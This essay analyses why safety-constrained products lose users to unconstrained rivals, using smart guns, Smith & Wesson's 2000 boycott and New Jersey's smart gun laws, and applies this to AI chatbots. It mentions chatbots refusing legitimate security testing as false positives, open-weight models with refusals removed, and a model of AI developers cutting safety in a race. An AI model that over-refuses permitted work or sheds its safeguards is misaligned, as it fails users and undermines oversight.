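# Why safety-constrained products lose to unconstrained rivals, and what this means for AI

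## What makes users leave a safety-constrained product

A safety-constrained product blocks some uses for the sake of safety. Examples include a car that will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt and a chatbot that will not explain how to make a nerve agent. Usually someone else sells, gives away or smuggles a substitute that permits the blocked use. Some constrained products have failed against these substitutes, while others have competed successfully, even at a higher price.

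Two typical customers show why people might choose a product with fewer safety constraints. A mother who keeps a pistol at home for self-defense is considering a smart gun, which is designed to fire only for an authorized user, so that her small son couldn't fire it. But *Technologies of Violence* (Blocher and Buccafusco, 2025) reports that one recent model costs two to three times as much as a standard handgun, and she wonders whether a wet finger or dead battery would stop it from firing when she needed it. An ordinary pistol has neither drawback. An engineer, whose employer pays him to test its network's security by breaking in, asks his usual chatbot to write the attack code, and it declines. He can write the code himself, use a service with looser rules, or download an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can run and alter) from which someone has already removed the refusals.

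The ordinary pistol and the looser service are unconstrained rivals, which are substitutes that permit the blocked uses, legally or otherwise. A user defects when she moves some or all of her use to a rival. Her switching cost is the money, effort, skill, legal risk and lost convenience involved in the move. For the engineer, it may be a few minutes. A false positive occurs when a constraint blocks a legitimate use by mistake, as with the wet finger and the engineer's test. Users may put up with false positives if the constrained product has a capability lead, meaning it outperforms the rival on the uses both permit.

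### Three kinds of user

Some people want the constraint. The mother wants it for her son, and many firms want it in the chatbots they offer their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking. Such an agency would pay extra for a model that declines to give such advice.

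The engineer is a legitimate user whom the constraint obstructs, even though he doesn't object to its purpose. The number of users like him depends largely on how well the maker designs the constraint. A better fingerprint sensor, or a better test of who is asking and why, can obstruct fewer of them without letting anyone dangerous through.

Some people want exactly what the constraint blocks, such as a thief with a stolen pistol or a would-be poisoner who asks a chatbot for help. A seller can lose their business without regret, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on what they can use instead. If a mother buys a gun that only she can fire, it won't fire for a thief or her small son, whatever other guns are on the market, because they didn't choose it. The poisoner chooses his own chatbot and can switch to another, so a refusal stops him only if the alternatives also refuse, work badly,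 or take more skill than he has.

A seller who looks only at how many customers leave will not distinguish borderline users from malicious ones. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes a fictional safety chief who fears that strict safeguards will send "high-paying borderline and malicious users" to a laxer competitor. The scenario isn't evidence of how users behave. The worry is natural, but it combines two very different losses. Borderline users may well be engineers with honest work to do, and losing them reduces revenue without making the product safer.

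### Who gets the benefit

A safety constraint can have a private benefit, which is the safety it gives the buyer, and an external benefit, which is the safety it gives other people. Smart guns offer both. Ilana Cohen, writing on smart gun law, cites an estimate that up to 90 percent of the guns minors use in suicides, unintentional shootings and school shootings come from the child's own home or a relative's. Much of that harm falls on the gun owner's household, though the victims of school shootings are mostly other people's children. Cohen also notes that thieves take some 380,000 guns a year from private owners. If those guns would not fire for a thief, the people he later robs would be safer, even though they did not pay for the lock. *"Smart" Guns* (Cook and Leitzel, 2002) treats the technology as a way to reduce the harm gun ownership does to outsiders while keeping its benefits, with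 the result depending on how costly it is to transfer the "key" to a new user. With chatbots, even more of the benefit is external. An engineer gains almost nothing from a chatbot's refusal to explain nerve agents, since he would never have asked about them.

Buyers purchase too little of anything that mostly benefits others. Suppose a lock adds 30 to the price of a gun and yields safety worth 100, of which the buyer's household receives 10. She won't pay 30 for a benefit of 10, so society forgoes a net gain of 70. Blocher and Buccafusco state the general principle that a market will be undersupplied when decisionmakers bear all the costs but don't receive all the benefits. This is the usual economic case for a subsidy or a mandate.

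Buyers can receive a small share of a safety product's benefit even when the product plainly works. This has been measured for LoJack, a hidden device that blocks nothing but helps police find a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars carry one, so it gives some protection to every car parked nearby. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated that owners who install LoJack receive less than ten percent of its total social benefit, and that in high-crime areas an additional unit had been worth as much as 15 times its cost to society. According to the NBER's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, every three units in central cities eliminated one theft a year. The ten percent figure may not apply to guns or chatbots, because it depends on concealment. If thieves could spot the device, they would take the next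 car.

Buyers can also misjudge their own share of the benefit. Blocher and Buccafusco report that US road safety regulators found that people who had never used a rearview camera valued it far less than people who had. The regulators went on to require cameras in new cars. Buyers act on the safety they expect, and first-time buyers of a new safety feature have little information on which to base that expectation.

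### When leaving pays

These considerations fit into one inequality. A user who must pick a single product leaves the constrained one when

f·d > s + k + (q_c − q_u) − (p_c − p_u)

The share of the user's desired uses that the constraint blocks is f, and d is what she would lose if it blocked all of them. The private safety benefit is s, and the switching cost is k. Quality is q and price is p, with the subscript c for the constrained product and u for the unconstrained rival. The inequality compares the value of staying, q_c − f·d + s − p_c, with the value of leaving, q_u − p_u − k. Neither value includes the external benefit, except to the extent that the user cares about strangers and counts their safety in s.

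Suppose prices are equal, so the last bracket is zero, and the constrained product has a clear lead, with q_c = 100, d = 100, q_u = 80, s = 5 and k = 10. The right-hand side is then 35, and the user leaves when the constraint blocks more than 35 percent of what she wants to do. Now suppose the rival improves to q_u = 95, the private safety benefit falls to zero, and switching becomes easy, with k = 2. The right-hand side drops to 7, so the same user leaves once f passes 7 percent. Of the 28-point drop in the threshold, 15 points come from the rival's improvement in quality, which the constrained seller can do little about except by staying ahead.

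Even a low failure rate may not reassure a gun owner, because a person who reaches for a pistol that will not fire can be worse off than one who had no pistol and ran. The harm from a failure, d, can therefore far exceed the gun's value in ordinary times. If d is 5,000 in the first example, the threshold falls from 35 percent to 0.7 percent. A sensor that works 99 times in 100 fails more often than that, so the mother's worry about the wet finger is rational.

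Many users can keep the constrained product and use a rival only for the blocked tasks, which is called splitting. In the first example, if both products are free, a user who splits gains 80f, the rival's quality multiplied by the blocked share of her tasks, and loses the switching cost of 10. Splitting beats staying when 80f > 10, or when f exceeds 12.5 percent. Leaving entirely is never better than splitting, because a user who splits keeps the better product for everything it permits, along with its safety benefit.

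| Share of uses blocked | Stay | Split | Leave entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 93 | 70 |
| 20% | 85 | 91 | 70 |
| 50% | 55 | 85 | 70 |

With the stronger rival of the second example, splitting starts to pay at a little over 2 percent.

The result changes if the second product costs money. If each product in the first example costs 20, splitting is never the best option, and the user stays until f reaches 35 percent and then leaves for good. The mother is closer to this case, because a second pistol costs as much as the first, and an unlocked one in the house would undo the protection she bought the smart gun for. The engineer, by contrast, can open another browser tab. Splitting should therefore be common among chatbot users and rare among gun buyers. It is also hard for a seller to see, because the engineer keeps paying his subscription even though, for the blocked task, the constraint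 affects him no more than if he had left.

### What the rule leaves out

The inequality represents a constraint as a measurable nuisance, but some people object to constraints for reasons that no adjustment of f or k captures. Guns are markers of identity for many Americans, and Blocher and Buccafusco record a common saying among owners that safety is "between the ears". Someone who holds that view may take a trigger lock as a comment on his competence and might turn it down at any price. Distrust is another such reason. A buyer may suspect that the lock is a first step toward a ban on pistols without one, or that a chatbot that screens his questions also reports them. Showing him that the product works well will not dispel either suspicion.

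Third parties can also keep a constrained product from reaching buyers. If other gun owners boycott shops that stock smart guns, the shops may stop selling the guns before the mother can compare the two display cases, and her own f and s then have no effect on the outcome. Low sales of a constrained product may therefore reflect buyers' opinions of it or opponents' pressure on its distributors, and we can't tell which from the sales figure alone.

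### Sellers in a safety race

The rule also holds quality, price and the share of blocked uses fixed, although sellers set all of them in response to one another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of how such rivalry can reduce safety. They modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and thought the model would suit other races with a large prize for arriving first. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level z between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability z and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, so e measures how much a team minds losing. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount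 ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth z·e, so the expected gain is z·e·ε/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in those cases, so the expected loss is ε/n. Gain and loss balance at z = µ/(e·n), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If e were 0.5 instead, two teams would choose full safety.

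The race model assumes that the winner takes everything and that all safety work sets a firm back, but these assumptions may not hold in a product market, where a chatbot maker would cut safety by loosening refusals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, drop the winner-take-all prize. In their model, two firms either release a product at once or test it first, and a firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half the market. Even if testing would reveal every fault and an untested release loses money on average, both firms release early when the expected gain from being first exceeds that loss. Switching costs are one source of that gain, so the friction that keeps users with a constrained product also raises the reward for signing them up before a more careful rival does. Fear of disaster can instead lead firms to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*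 (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster race when the risk is low but restrain themselves, without any outside rule, when it is high enough. The assumption that safety sets a firm back matters more for refusals. In Tsoy's model, firms that build on a language model lose reputation or face penalties when it causes accidents, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. But Tsoy sets catastrophic risks aside and assumes that extra safety spending never makes the language model less useful. That is plausible for training a travel agency's chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but much less plausible for a refusal that makes a user leave.

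## Smith &amp; Wesson's 2000 safety agreement and the boycott

On March 17, 2000, Smith & Wesson, then the largest handgun maker in the United States, signed an agreement with the federal government, two states and eleven cities and counties. It promised to fit locks to its guns, develop a smart gun and hold its dealers to a code of conduct. In the next financial year its sales fell by more than a third. No smart gun had gone on sale by then, and the company's pistols fired just as they had before the agreement. Customers therefore did not leave because a lock might fail them, so the inequality in the previous section, which depends on the share of uses a product blocks, cannot explain why they left.

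Colt's Manufacturing had already faced a similar backlash. In the 1990s it used federal research money to build a prototype pistol that fired only when it picked up a radio signal from a device on the owner's wrist. In late 1997 its chief executive, Ron Stewart, wrote a trade magazine editorial urging the industry to develop such guns and to accept a federal permit for gun owners. Gun owners called for a boycott, Stewart lost his job, and Colt later dropped the project. Because Stewart proposed both together, it's unclear whether the guns alone would have angered anyone.

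### Why the company signed

Smith & Wesson signed the agreement to end the lawsuits against it. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by a website critical of the gun industry, traces those lawsuits to the 1998 settlement between the states and the tobacco companies. New Orleans sued Smith & Wesson in October 1998 for selling guns without locks or other safety devices, and dozens of cities then sued the industry. By March 2000 the company faced more than 30 suits. HUD, the federal housing department, had also threatened a class action on behalf of the country's roughly 3,200 public housing authorities. President Clinton said the aim was to change how the industry marketed guns, not to collect money.

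In January 2000 Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, agreed to secret talks. Glock's general counsel, Paul Jannuzzo, joined in February. Shultz thought smart guns were technically feasible, but Jannuzzo doubted it. Glock withdrew in early March. Shultz was under pressure from Tomkins, the British conglomerate that owned Smith & Wesson and wanted to sell it. That year he conceded to Robert Hausman, who covered the affair for the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, that the agreement amounted to "government extortion" and that many of its provisions would do little to stop crime. But he thought the lawsuits were more likely than its customers to destroy the company.

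### The terms

The full text of the agreement is online in *Settlement Document*, posted by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA). Smith & Wesson had to supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days and build a lock into every gun within 24 months. It also had to spend 2 percent of its annual firearms revenue on "authorized user technology", meaning smart-gun technology, and include it in all new designs within 36 months. This was a substantial sum for the company. Its total sales were $112 million in the year to April 2000, according to accounts that its later buyer, Saf-T-Hammer (2001), filed with the securities regulator. Two percent of firearms revenue would therefore have been at most $2.2 million, compared with the $1.6 million the company spent on all research that year.

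The 36-month deadline did not cover designs already in production. The company's best-selling revolver, the Model 10, belonged to a line it had made continuously since 1899. A maker that kept selling old designs could have put off the smart gun for decades. Police forces and the military could also get exemptions by certifying a need.

The dealer code was stricter, and Smith & Wesson could sell only through dealers who accepted it in writing. Dealers had to lock their stock in a safe or vault at night, carry at least $1 million of liability insurance where they could get it, and put their staff through annual training and an exam. A customer had to pass a safety course or test before taking a gun home, and a customer who bought several handguns could take only one that day and had to wait 14 days for the rest. Dealers could not sell at a gun show unless every seller there ran background checks.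 They could not sell magazines holding more than ten rounds, no matter when they were made, and they had to sell "only firearms that comport with the design criteria of this Agreement". A five-member oversight commission, with one member chosen by Smith & Wesson, could order the company to stop selling to a dealer.

### The clauses that depended on rivals

A conditional mandate is a legal duty or promise that takes effect only when a stated event occurs. The agreement contained two that depended on what other gun makers did. Smith & Wesson would put smart gun technology into all its firearms, including old designs, if the eight makers and importers with the largest US sales agreed to do the same. If other makers accepted stronger reforms than those in the agreement, Smith & Wesson would adopt them too, once those makers and the existing signatories together accounted for half of US handgun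 sales.

The company had a clear reason to want the top-eight condition. If it alone had put a lock on every gun, a buyer who wanted an unlocked one could have bought a Ruger at the same store. That buyer would have had few alternatives if all eight makers had committed. But the condition gave each of the eight a veto, and the last to agree would have had the most to gain by refusing, because it would have been the only large seller of unlocked guns.

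The half-the-market condition was easier to meet. According to the federal firearms bureau's *Annual Firearms Manufacturing and Export Report* (2002), Smith & Wesson made about 17 percent of American-made handguns in 2000, Sturm Ruger 27 percent and Beretta's US company 7 percent. Leaving imports aside, those three would have been just enough. Ruger and Beretta refused to sign anything, and neither clause took effect. New Jersey's 2002 smart gun law and some AI developers' safety promises have since used similar conditions.

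The conditions protected Smith & Wesson only against the later, more ambitious steps. The dealer code was unconditional and applied to the company's dealers regardless of what other gun makers did. A shop owner who disliked the code could drop Smith & Wesson and keep selling other brands, so this part of the agreement left the company most exposed to its rivals.

### The boycott

The NRA called the deal a sellout within three days, and Gun Owners of America called for a boycott of "Clinton & Wesson". Glock, afraid of losing police contracts, briefly reconsidered signing but then refused. Hausman reports that advertisers threatened to leave gun magazines that ran Smith & Wesson's advertisements, and that organizations threatened to pull out of shooting matches it sponsored. A distributor that reportedly handled a quarter of the company's sales began to reconsider its contract. In June, Smith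 & Wesson announced it would stop making guns for most of July, citing in part the reaction of some consumers. By September, Shultz had left his post.

The agreement's sponsors tried to reward the company. Twenty-eight cities and counties said that when buying guns for their police, they would favor makers that endorsed a code of conduct, and several attorneys general opened antitrust investigations into the makers that had not signed. Seven of those makers, including Colt, and the industry's trade association sued HUD's secretary and other officials over the purchasing plan. Police orders could not have made up the loss in any case. Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), its annual report to the securities regulator, puts law enforcement at about 15 percent of handgun sales and American consumers at about 65 percent.

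In May 2001 Tomkins sold Smith & Wesson for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, an Arizona start-up that made trigger locks. Tomkins had paid $112.5 million for it in 1987, according to the Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. The gap between the two prices is a poor measure of the boycott's effect because the buyer also took on the lawsuits and guaranteed a $30 million debt to Tomkins. The Los Angeles Times (2001) attributed the low price to the litigation as well as to lost sales.

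### How much the boycott cost

Smoking Gun quotes a press report that sales fell by "nearly 40 percent" in the year after the agreement. The audited accounts show a similar drop of 37 percent, from net sales of $112.0 million in the year to April 2000 to $70.7 million in the year to April 2001. Exports fell by only 8 percent, so sales within the United States fell by about 42 percent. The company lost $57.6 million that year, although half of the loss was a $29 million write-down of goodwill, an accounting asset left over from the 1987 purchase.

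Other makers were also doing badly. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported in the week of the sale that handgun sales were down across the country, and suggested that falling crime had led fewer people to want a gun for self-defense. According to ATF's *Annual Firearms Manufacturing and Export Report* (2003) and its predecessor, American makers produced 26 percent fewer handguns in 2001 than in 2000, while Smith & Wesson produced 30 percent fewer. Those totals suggest that the boycott had very little effect on the company, but they combine pistols and revolvers, which fared differently.

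| Handguns made in the US | 2000 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistols, all makers | 962,901 | 626,836 | −35% |
| Pistols, Smith & Wesson | 90,406 | 63,235 | −30% |
| Revolvers, all makers | 318,960 | 320,143 | 0% |
| Revolvers, Smith & Wesson | 130,587 | 92,325 | −29% |
| Revolvers, Sturm Ruger | 112,113 | 150,844 | +35% |

Smith & Wesson did slightly better than the market in pistols, but revolvers were its main business. Its revolver output fell by about 38,000 while the overall revolver market held steady, and output at Ruger, which had refused to sign the agreement, rose by about 39,000. Ruger's pistol output halved in the same year, so it may have had spare capacity to make revolvers, but it still needed buyers for them. The shift in revolvers is the clearest sign in the figures that customers moved to a rival.

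The comparison also starts too late, because the boycott had been running for nine months by the end of 2000 and had already reduced that year's sales. An exhibit in Saf-T-Hammer's filing gives Smith & Wesson's sales for calendar 2000 as $84.4 million. Comparing that figure with the two financial years that overlap it implies that sales from May to December 2000 were about $27.5 million lower than in the same months of 1999, and that sales from January to April 2001 were about $13.8 million lower than a year earlier. Two thirds of the loss came in the first eight months after April 2000, mostly before the year in which national output fell by a quarter. The boycott probably accounts for most of the 37 percent fall and a weak market for the rest, though the figures don't allow a precise division.

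### What the boycotters were punishing

The gun-rights case against the agreement was mainly about who gets to make the rules. In NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), the NRA's chief lobbyist, James Jay Baker, called the deal an intrusion into the legislative process. He argued that Smith & Wesson had bargained away the rights of dealers and gun owners who had no part in the negotiations, while criminals would go on as before. He added that the deal would not end most of the lawsuits. Beretta's general counsel told the trade press that rewarding such suits would encourage people to use litigation to extort money from any industry. The objection is serious because a city that cannot persuade a legislature to require safety courses can still get them by suing until a company agrees, without a vote by the people who must take them.

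Baker complained of arbitrary changes to gun design but did not single out the smart gun. The dealers Hausman quotes were angry about other things. A Florida shop owner with 1,000 pistols could not afford a vault big enough to hold them and resented being told he couldn't sell a legal magazine. A dealer in Georgia said nobody would go through the required training to stock a single line of handguns. Locks can hardly have been the grievance, since Smith & Wesson and seven other makers had agreed to supply them in 1997 without a comparable revolt.

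Smith & Wesson's recovery also suggests that the smart gun was not the main cause of the boycott. Under its new owners, the company openly kept developing an electronic smart gun. Its annual report records $1.3 million of federal reimbursement for the project in the year to April 2002, up from $820,000 the year before, and more than 20 patent filings. Customers came back anyway. Sales in the three months to July 2002 were $20.6 million, up from $11.2 million a year earlier, according to Smith & Wesson (2002) in its next quarterly filing. Demand for guns had risen after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, if customers had objected mainly to the smart gun, its continued development should have kept more of them away.

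The dealer code and the deal with the government are harder to separate as causes of the boycott. On a literal reading, which the NRA shared, the code covered other makers' guns, because it required authorized dealers to sell only firearms that met the agreement's design standards. In April 2000 Smith & Wesson published a "clarification" that limited most of the dealer terms to its own products. If the coverage of other brands had been the only grievance, the boycott should then have eased, but the company closed its plants for most of July. However, dealers may have doubted that the clarification would hold, since the agreement was enforceable as a court order and the clarification was only one party's reading of it.

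In its annual report, Smith & Wesson attributed its recovery to mostly political causes, including the surge in demand after September 11, renewed patriotism, the company's return to American ownership, a friendlier administration in Washington and the fading of the backlash. By then nobody was enforcing the dealer code either. Because the code lapsed around the time the alliance with the Clinton administration ended, it is hard to separate their effects. Most likely, shop owners objected to the code, which would have cost them money, and their customers objected to a company they thought had changed sides. The smart gun promise was at most a minor cause of the backlash.

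### The charge that little had changed

Gun-control advocates attacked the agreement too. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) called it a sham. The group pointed out that Smith & Wesson already supplied trigger locks, met the size and quality standards, and was working on a smart gun. The clarification had removed much of what remained. The gun-show rule no longer applied to private sales or to other makers' guns, a dealer could satisfy the rule on unaccompanied minors by posting a sign, and an NRA pistol course would probably count as safety training. A spokesman for Smith & Wesson had told the press that the deal would change little about how the company did business but would save it a lot in legal costs.

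The Violence Policy Center judged the agreement as the company interpreted it, while the NRA judged it as written. Only the oversight commission or a court could have settled which version bound the dealers, and neither did. The charge of a sham is overstated for the smart gun, because the fixed share of revenue and the three-year deadline were new commitments, even with old designs exempt. But Smith & Wesson still faced the full political backlash of a strict agreement, even though it told its dealers that the terms were mild.

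### How the lawsuits went away

Signing made sense only while the lawsuits looked more expensive than the boycott, and the industry was already working to block the lawsuits. By 2000 it had persuaded 13 states to bar cities from suing gun makers, and about 28 states had such laws by mid-2002, according to Smith & Wesson's annual report. Courts dismissed other suits, including those brought by Bridgeport, Miami-Dade and Atlanta, which had all signed the agreement.

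Andrew Cuomo, who negotiated the deal as HUD's secretary, later recalled that the approaching presidential election ended his talks with other gun makers. They expected George W. Bush to give them immunity if he won, so they could wait. Bush won, and his administration abandoned the agreement. HUD told Smith & Wesson informally that it would not enforce the terms, although nobody rescinded them in writing.

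By July 2002, Smith & Wesson had received almost nothing for signing the agreement. Nine of the eleven cities and counties that signed had suits pending against the company and had promised to dismiss them, but none had done so on the agreed terms. The company argued that the agreement was not binding, partly because it had received nothing in return. Its rivals had promised nothing, yet the same state immunity laws protected them, and they had kept their customers.

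In 2005 Congress extended the protection to the whole country with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The act bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over harm that other people cause by using guns unlawfully, and it required courts to dismiss such suits already under way. Its exceptions include suits against sellers who knowingly break the laws on selling or marketing guns, suits against dealers who hand a gun to someone they should know is dangerous, and suits over some defects that cause injury when a person uses the gun as intended. A city could no longer expect to win damages because a maker had left out a lock that would have stopped a thief, so makers faced little legal risk in leaving it out. But the act also required licensed sellers to provide a lock or other secure storage device with every handgun they sold to the public, which extended to all brands a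 promise Smith & Wesson had made in 2000.

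## New Jersey's smart gun mandate and the Armatix pistol, 2002–2019

Smith & Wesson had promised to put smart gun technology into all its firearms only if its largest rivals did the same. In December 2002 New Jersey enacted a law that a single manufacturer could trigger. Within three years after any manufacturer delivered a smart gun to a dealer anywhere in the United States, New Jersey's dealers would have to stop selling almost all other handguns. The sponsors, state senators Loretta Weinberg and Richard Codey, wanted to give companies a reason to develop the technology. But no smart gun reached the American market for nearly two decades, according to The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence. Weinberg came to see the law as an obstacle, and the state replaced it in 2019.

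### How the countdown worked

The text of the law, the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130*, defined a personalized handgun as one with built-in technology that lets only "an authorized or recognized user" fire it. The maker had to include the technology from the start, and it had to be hard to deactivate. Radio tags, fingerprint readers and magnetic codes were all acceptable. The gun also had to be as reliable as the maker required its ordinary handguns to be or, if the maker had no such standard, as reliable as the industry generally required. The attorney general decided whether a gun passed. The ban would then arrive in three steps:

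1. Every six months, the attorney general reports on whether personalized handguns are available for retail sale. They count as available once one manufacturer has delivered one production model to a licensed dealer in New Jersey "or any other state". A prototype does not count.
2. About two years after reporting that such guns are available, the attorney general tells the State Police to list the models that dealers may sell. The police have six months to do so.
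3. About six months after dealers receive the list, it becomes a crime for them to sell any handgun that is not personalized, apart from antiques.

The countdown would therefore last two and a half to three years, depending on how quickly the police worked. The new gun's sales and price did not matter.

Police officers, the armed forces and competitors in certain shooting matches could keep buying ordinary handguns. The police exemption would last until a commission drawn mostly from law enforcement decided that smart guns were good enough for police use. Gun owners could fairly ask why they should have to rely on smart guns before the police did.

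### Who would sell the first one

A start-up with nothing else to sell stood to gain a lot from the law, because if its smart gun was the first to qualify, it might have New Jersey's civilian handgun market almost to itself for a while. An established maker would no longer be able to sell its ordinary pistols in New Jersey's shops, and it also risked angering customers in the other 49 states. The boycott of Smith & Wesson had followed an agreement that bound only its own dealers, so a company that triggered a statewide ban on nearly every brand of handgun could expect at least as much anger.

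A dealer had even less to gain, since a shop in California might earn a modest profit on a few pistols, and gun owners across the country would blame it for a handgun ban in New Jersey. In MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide*, David Kopel, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, asked who would want to sell a smart gun on those terms.

Gun-rights activists outside New Jersey could not vote out its legislators, but they could boycott a local shop. A single delivery by any maker, anywhere, was enough to start New Jersey's countdown, so they had reason to go after every shop that showed an interest. Opponents also had to deter every maker, whereas any one of Smith & Wesson's large rivals could have blocked its stricter promise. Deterring every maker was feasible only because so few companies were trying to sell smart guns.

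### The Armatix iP1

The German company Armatix came closest. Its iP1 was a .22-caliber pistol, a small caliber for self-defense, and it came with a wristwatch containing a radio chip. Once the owner paired the two, the pistol fired only within 10 inches of the watch, and a light on the grip turned green when the watch was close enough. The owner could also disable the pistol with a timer or a PIN code entered on the watch.

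In February 2014 the Washington Post reported that the iP1 was on sale at the Oak Tree Gun Club, a large gun store and shooting range near Los Angeles. Customers and activists attacked the store online, and one wrote that it owed New Jersey an apology. The store then denied ever offering the gun, according to a follow-up story reprinted in the Press Herald. But its owner, James Mitchell, had already told the Post at length why he stocked it, and Armatix supplied photographs of the pistol in the store's gun cabinet.

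That spring Andy Raymond, co-owner of Engage Armament in Rockville, Maryland, said he would sell the iP1. Allison Keyes reported for NPR that he received hundreds of calls and e-mails, some threatening to burn down his shop. The Christian Science Monitor's *Death threats stop gun store from selling 'smart' gun. Why?* adds that people threatened to kill him and his dog. Raymond did not support gun control. He thought the pistol might suit people who otherwise wouldn't keep a gun at home because they had children, and he said that anyone who believed in gun rights should not want any gun prohibited. He dropped the plan at the start of May.

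The protesters may have been too late, because the law's test was delivery to a dealer, whether or not a customer ever bought the gun, and the pistol in Oak Tree's cabinet had presumably already met it. Jeff Welty, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, noted that year that the threshold might already have been passed. He also thought the ban was probably unconstitutional, because the legislature had written it before the Supreme Court's main rulings on gun rights in 2008 and 2010, but a dealer facing threats could not wait for a court to decide.

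After Raymond backed down, Weinberg offered to have the mandate repealed if the NRA publicly agreed not to obstruct the technology. Chris Cox, the NRA's legislative director, said only a full repeal would satisfy the group, and by June Weinberg had received no reply. Four Republicans in the state assembly had proposed unconditional repeal in January, in the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A113* (2014), but the bill died. The mandate stayed in force for another five years.

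### The attorney general's finding

The Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, was trying to get the law enforced. The attorney general was supposed to report on smart guns every six months, but the group said the reports had stopped in 2003. Its local chapter sued in May 2014 to make the state resume them. The attorney general issued a report in late November and the group dropped the case, according to Courthouse News.

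The *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014) concluded that the iP1 was not a personalized handgun. The law required that only an authorized user be able to fire the gun, but anyone could fire the iP1 if the watch was within 10 inches. An attacker could grab the pistol and fire it while close to the owner's wrist, or take the watch too. Because the design failed this requirement, the attorney general did not consider whether the pistol was reliable.

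The law had named radio tags as an acceptable technology, but on this reasoning a gun that relied on a ring or bracelet would probably fail too, because it detects the object and not the person. A fingerprint reader had a better chance of passing. The finding also meant that a dealer could sell the iP1 without starting the countdown to the ban, while a better gun that recognized its owner would still start it. NRA-ILA (2014) told New Jersey gun owners they could "breathe a sigh of relief".

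### The 2019 replacement

Weinberg spent years trying to replace the mandate with a milder one requiring shops to offer a smart gun alongside their other stock. Governor Chris Christie, a Republican, blocked her bill in January 2016 by leaving it unsigned at the end of the session. NRA-ILA welcomed this in *Persistent Anti-Gun Lawmakers Still Determined to Pass “Smart Gun” Bill* (2016), complaining that the bill replaced one bad mandate with another. The legislature passed the proposal again and Christie vetoed it, according to The Truth About Guns, a gun blog. His Democratic successor, Phil Murphy, signed a version in July 2019.

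The new law, the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019), repealed the ban on selling other handguns. It created a seven-member Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission, whose members include a pediatrician, a gun dealer or gun-rights advocate, and an expert in radio identification or biometrics. The commission sets performance standards and keeps a roster of approved models. A maker or "other entity" that proposes a gun pays for an independent laboratory to test it. The gun must be "reasonably resistant" to being fired by anyone but an authorized user, which is a looser standard than the one the iP1 had failed.

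Within 60 days of the first model joining the roster, every licensed dealer in the state must offer at least one approved smart gun, display it prominently and post a sign explaining its features. A dealer who sells the last one has 21 days to order another. Violations carry a fine of up to $500 for a first offense, up to $1,000 for a second, and a six-month license suspension after that. The mandate is still conditional, but triggering it now requires each shop to give up some display space and buy one pistol. The NRA opposed it anyway, and NRA-ILA (2019) predicted that the guns would go unsold.

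The commission has moved slowly. Murphy announced its public members in April 2021 (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*, 2021), and it began meeting in 2022. In June 2023 it adopted nine criteria (New Jersey Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission, *Public Session Meeting Minutes*, 2023). They require that a gun not go off when mishandled and not deform with use, but none requires it to fire when its owner pulls the trigger. *"Smart Guns," Dumb Policy* (NRA-ILA, 2023) emphasized this gap, and the complaint is fair, since buyers would worry most about reliability. The commission had looked for reliability standards generally used in the industry and found only one, which covers rough handling. It left the testing protocols for later.

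Under the ninth criterion, nobody can submit a gun without the consent of its maker or one of the maker's authorized distributors or dealers. The 2002 law had let any company trigger the mandate, even against its wishes. Under the commission's rule, a company that dislikes the mandate can choose not to apply. Biofire, a start-up that began taking orders for a smart gun in 2023, did not apply. Its chief executive, Kai Kloepfer, told The Trace that forcing shops to stock the gun would make them less willing to support it.

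By late 2026 the commission had still not announced an approved model. Giffords, a gun-control group, treats the dealers' duty in its 2026 description of the law as one that will begin once the first gun is on the roster. More than 300 gun shops therefore remain free to ignore smart guns.

### Did the law kill the product?

Weinberg conceded in 2014 that her law had done "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do". Her admission carries some weight because she sponsored the law, but she made it while offering the NRA a deal and had no special knowledge of gun makers' plans. Margot Hirsch, whose foundation supports smart gun development, has also called the law an obstacle. Her view is useful because, unlike the NRA, she has no interest in discrediting the technology.

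The dealers' retreat is better evidence. Two shops were ready to sell the iP1 but gave up under pressure from people who often cited New Jersey's law. Those people had other grievances too. Legislators had proposed similar mandates in California and in Congress, and some activists suspected the government wanted to use the technology to identify gun owners. Lawrence Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade group, said the reaction was unsurprising because people saw the gun as part of a push for gun control. Selling the gun would probably have been easier without New Jersey's law, but still difficult.

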